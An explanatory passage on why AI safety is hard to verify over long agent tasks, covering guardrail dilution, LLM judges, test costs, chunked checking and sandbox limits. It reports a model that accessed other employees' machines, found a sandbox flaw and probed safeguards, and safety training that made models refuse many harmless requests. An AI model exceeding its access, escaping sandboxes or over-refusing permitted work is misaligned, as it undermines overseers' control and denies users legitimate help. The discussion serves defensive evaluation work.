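Unlike addition, safe conduct has no short, exact definition that applies at every length. An ordinary program can check a 1,000-digit sum, in principle as easily as a ten-digit one. To judge GPT-5's refusals, however, Hadeliya and colleagues had to use a stronger model and a stricter prompt, because their usual judge missed refusals that proposed a harmless alternative to the harmful task. In the benchmark case at OpenAI, deciding what the model should have done required knowing that the user's instruction took priority over the benchmark's.

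An agent's conduct also becomes harder to judge as a task gets longer, because the judge has more to read. If the judge is another language model, it may suffer from the same dilution as the guardrails. A drop in detected violations could then mean that the agent is behaving better or that the judge is missing more of them.

A long sum contains the same kinds of step as a short one, as He and Wu found when they counted the situations in binary addition. But an agent that works for a week will probably meet situations that never arise in an hour, such as an expired password, a missing file, or a colleague's process running on the machine it needs. During OpenAI's later tests, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began to explore other machines, including some belonging to other employees. There may be no test long enough for an agent to meet every kind of situation that matters.

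A sum can also be checked step by step, and if every digit and carry is right, the whole sum is right. But a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action looks acceptable, as when the model handled two harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden token. OpenAI points out that a request in a conversation may look ordinary until one reads it together with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes from a different conversation.

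Language models can be much worse at recognising a harmful request when they have to piece it together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports tests of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with additional safety training. Both responded safely whenever they could find the harmful request directly in the text, but were less reliable when they had to infer it from scattered fragments. The safety training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1.6% in the original model to 41% and 36% in the two versions.

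Some people deliberately try to make a system behave unsafely, and a user who finds a weakness in a safeguard can exploit it repeatedly. The system itself may also search for weaknesses, as the long-running model did. In contrast, the long carries that make an addition network fail rarely occur in random 1,000-digit numbers.

Safe behaviour leaves more room for choice than addition, which has only one correct answer. An agent can often act acceptably in several ways, and it can usually stop and ask. Stopping to ask does not get harder as the task grows, provided the agent recognises when to do it. An outside monitor can also pause the agent, so safety need not depend on the agent being right at every step.

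### Testing and limiting long tasks

The most obvious remedy is to test the system on tasks as long as those people will give it. OpenAI now recommends that evaluations match real use in both the kind and length of tasks. This replaces an inference about longer tasks with a measurement, but it is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 100-hour tasks go wrong, a developer would need about 300 tests without a failure, or 30,000 hours of running time. Many copies can run in parallel, but a person or an automated grader also has to judge all that work. Hadeliya and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on harmless tasks beyond 10,000 tokens, partly because of the cost.

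Developers can also look for warning signs by changing a task's position but not its content. This adapts He and Wu's step-count test in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. For a language model, testers could put different amounts of neutral text before the same task. Hadeliya and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, and performance fell more slowly than when the text came between the task and the model's work on it.

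A change in behaviour under such a shift is a reason to distrust short tests. The absence of a change is weaker evidence in their favour, because the test covers only the features that someone thought to shift. Adding neutral text also dilutes the task, so testers need a comparison like the repeated passages used by Chen, Wu and Hu to separate the effect of dilution from the effect of position.

Another approach is to keep each input short, so that the system never reads more at once than it did in testing. This helped in the program-running experiments, where ordinary software deleted finished work. Chen, Wu and Hu applied this approach to guardrails by dividing long texts into chunks and checking each one, which improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%. A second method, which sharpened the attention of the parts of the network that find harmful passages, improved the average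 by 13%, and neither method required retraining.

A checker that reads one short chunk at a time cannot recognise harm spread over several unless something carries the relevant facts from one chunk to the next. For this purpose, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", brief notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could affect every later decision that relies on it. A system can also keep a user's restrictions word for word to avoid the summarization drift described earlier.

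Tests should also include deliberately difficult cases. Suppose a dangerous situation arises about once in 10,000 hours of ordinary work. A thousand random one-hour tests would have less than a 10% chance of including it, but it would occur about 100 times in a million hours of use. Testers can instead create such situations, for example by giving an instruction early that matters only much later, making two sets of instructions conflict, blocking the easiest way to finish a task, or scattering a harmful request over several files. OpenAI found that when its model improved on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. Such tests cover only dangers that someone has already seen or imagined, so developers also need random tests and monitoring after release.

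Limits on what an agent can do are useful because people can set them without predicting what it will try. They work only if the software that enforces them is sound, and OpenAI's model found a flaw in its sandbox within an hour. The libraries in Anthropic's project were not sandboxes, but a sandbox is also ordinary software, and people can state some of its rules exactly, such as which network addresses a program may reach. A proof that the sandbox enforces those rules would hold for a run of any length allowed by the proof's assumptions, whatever the model did.
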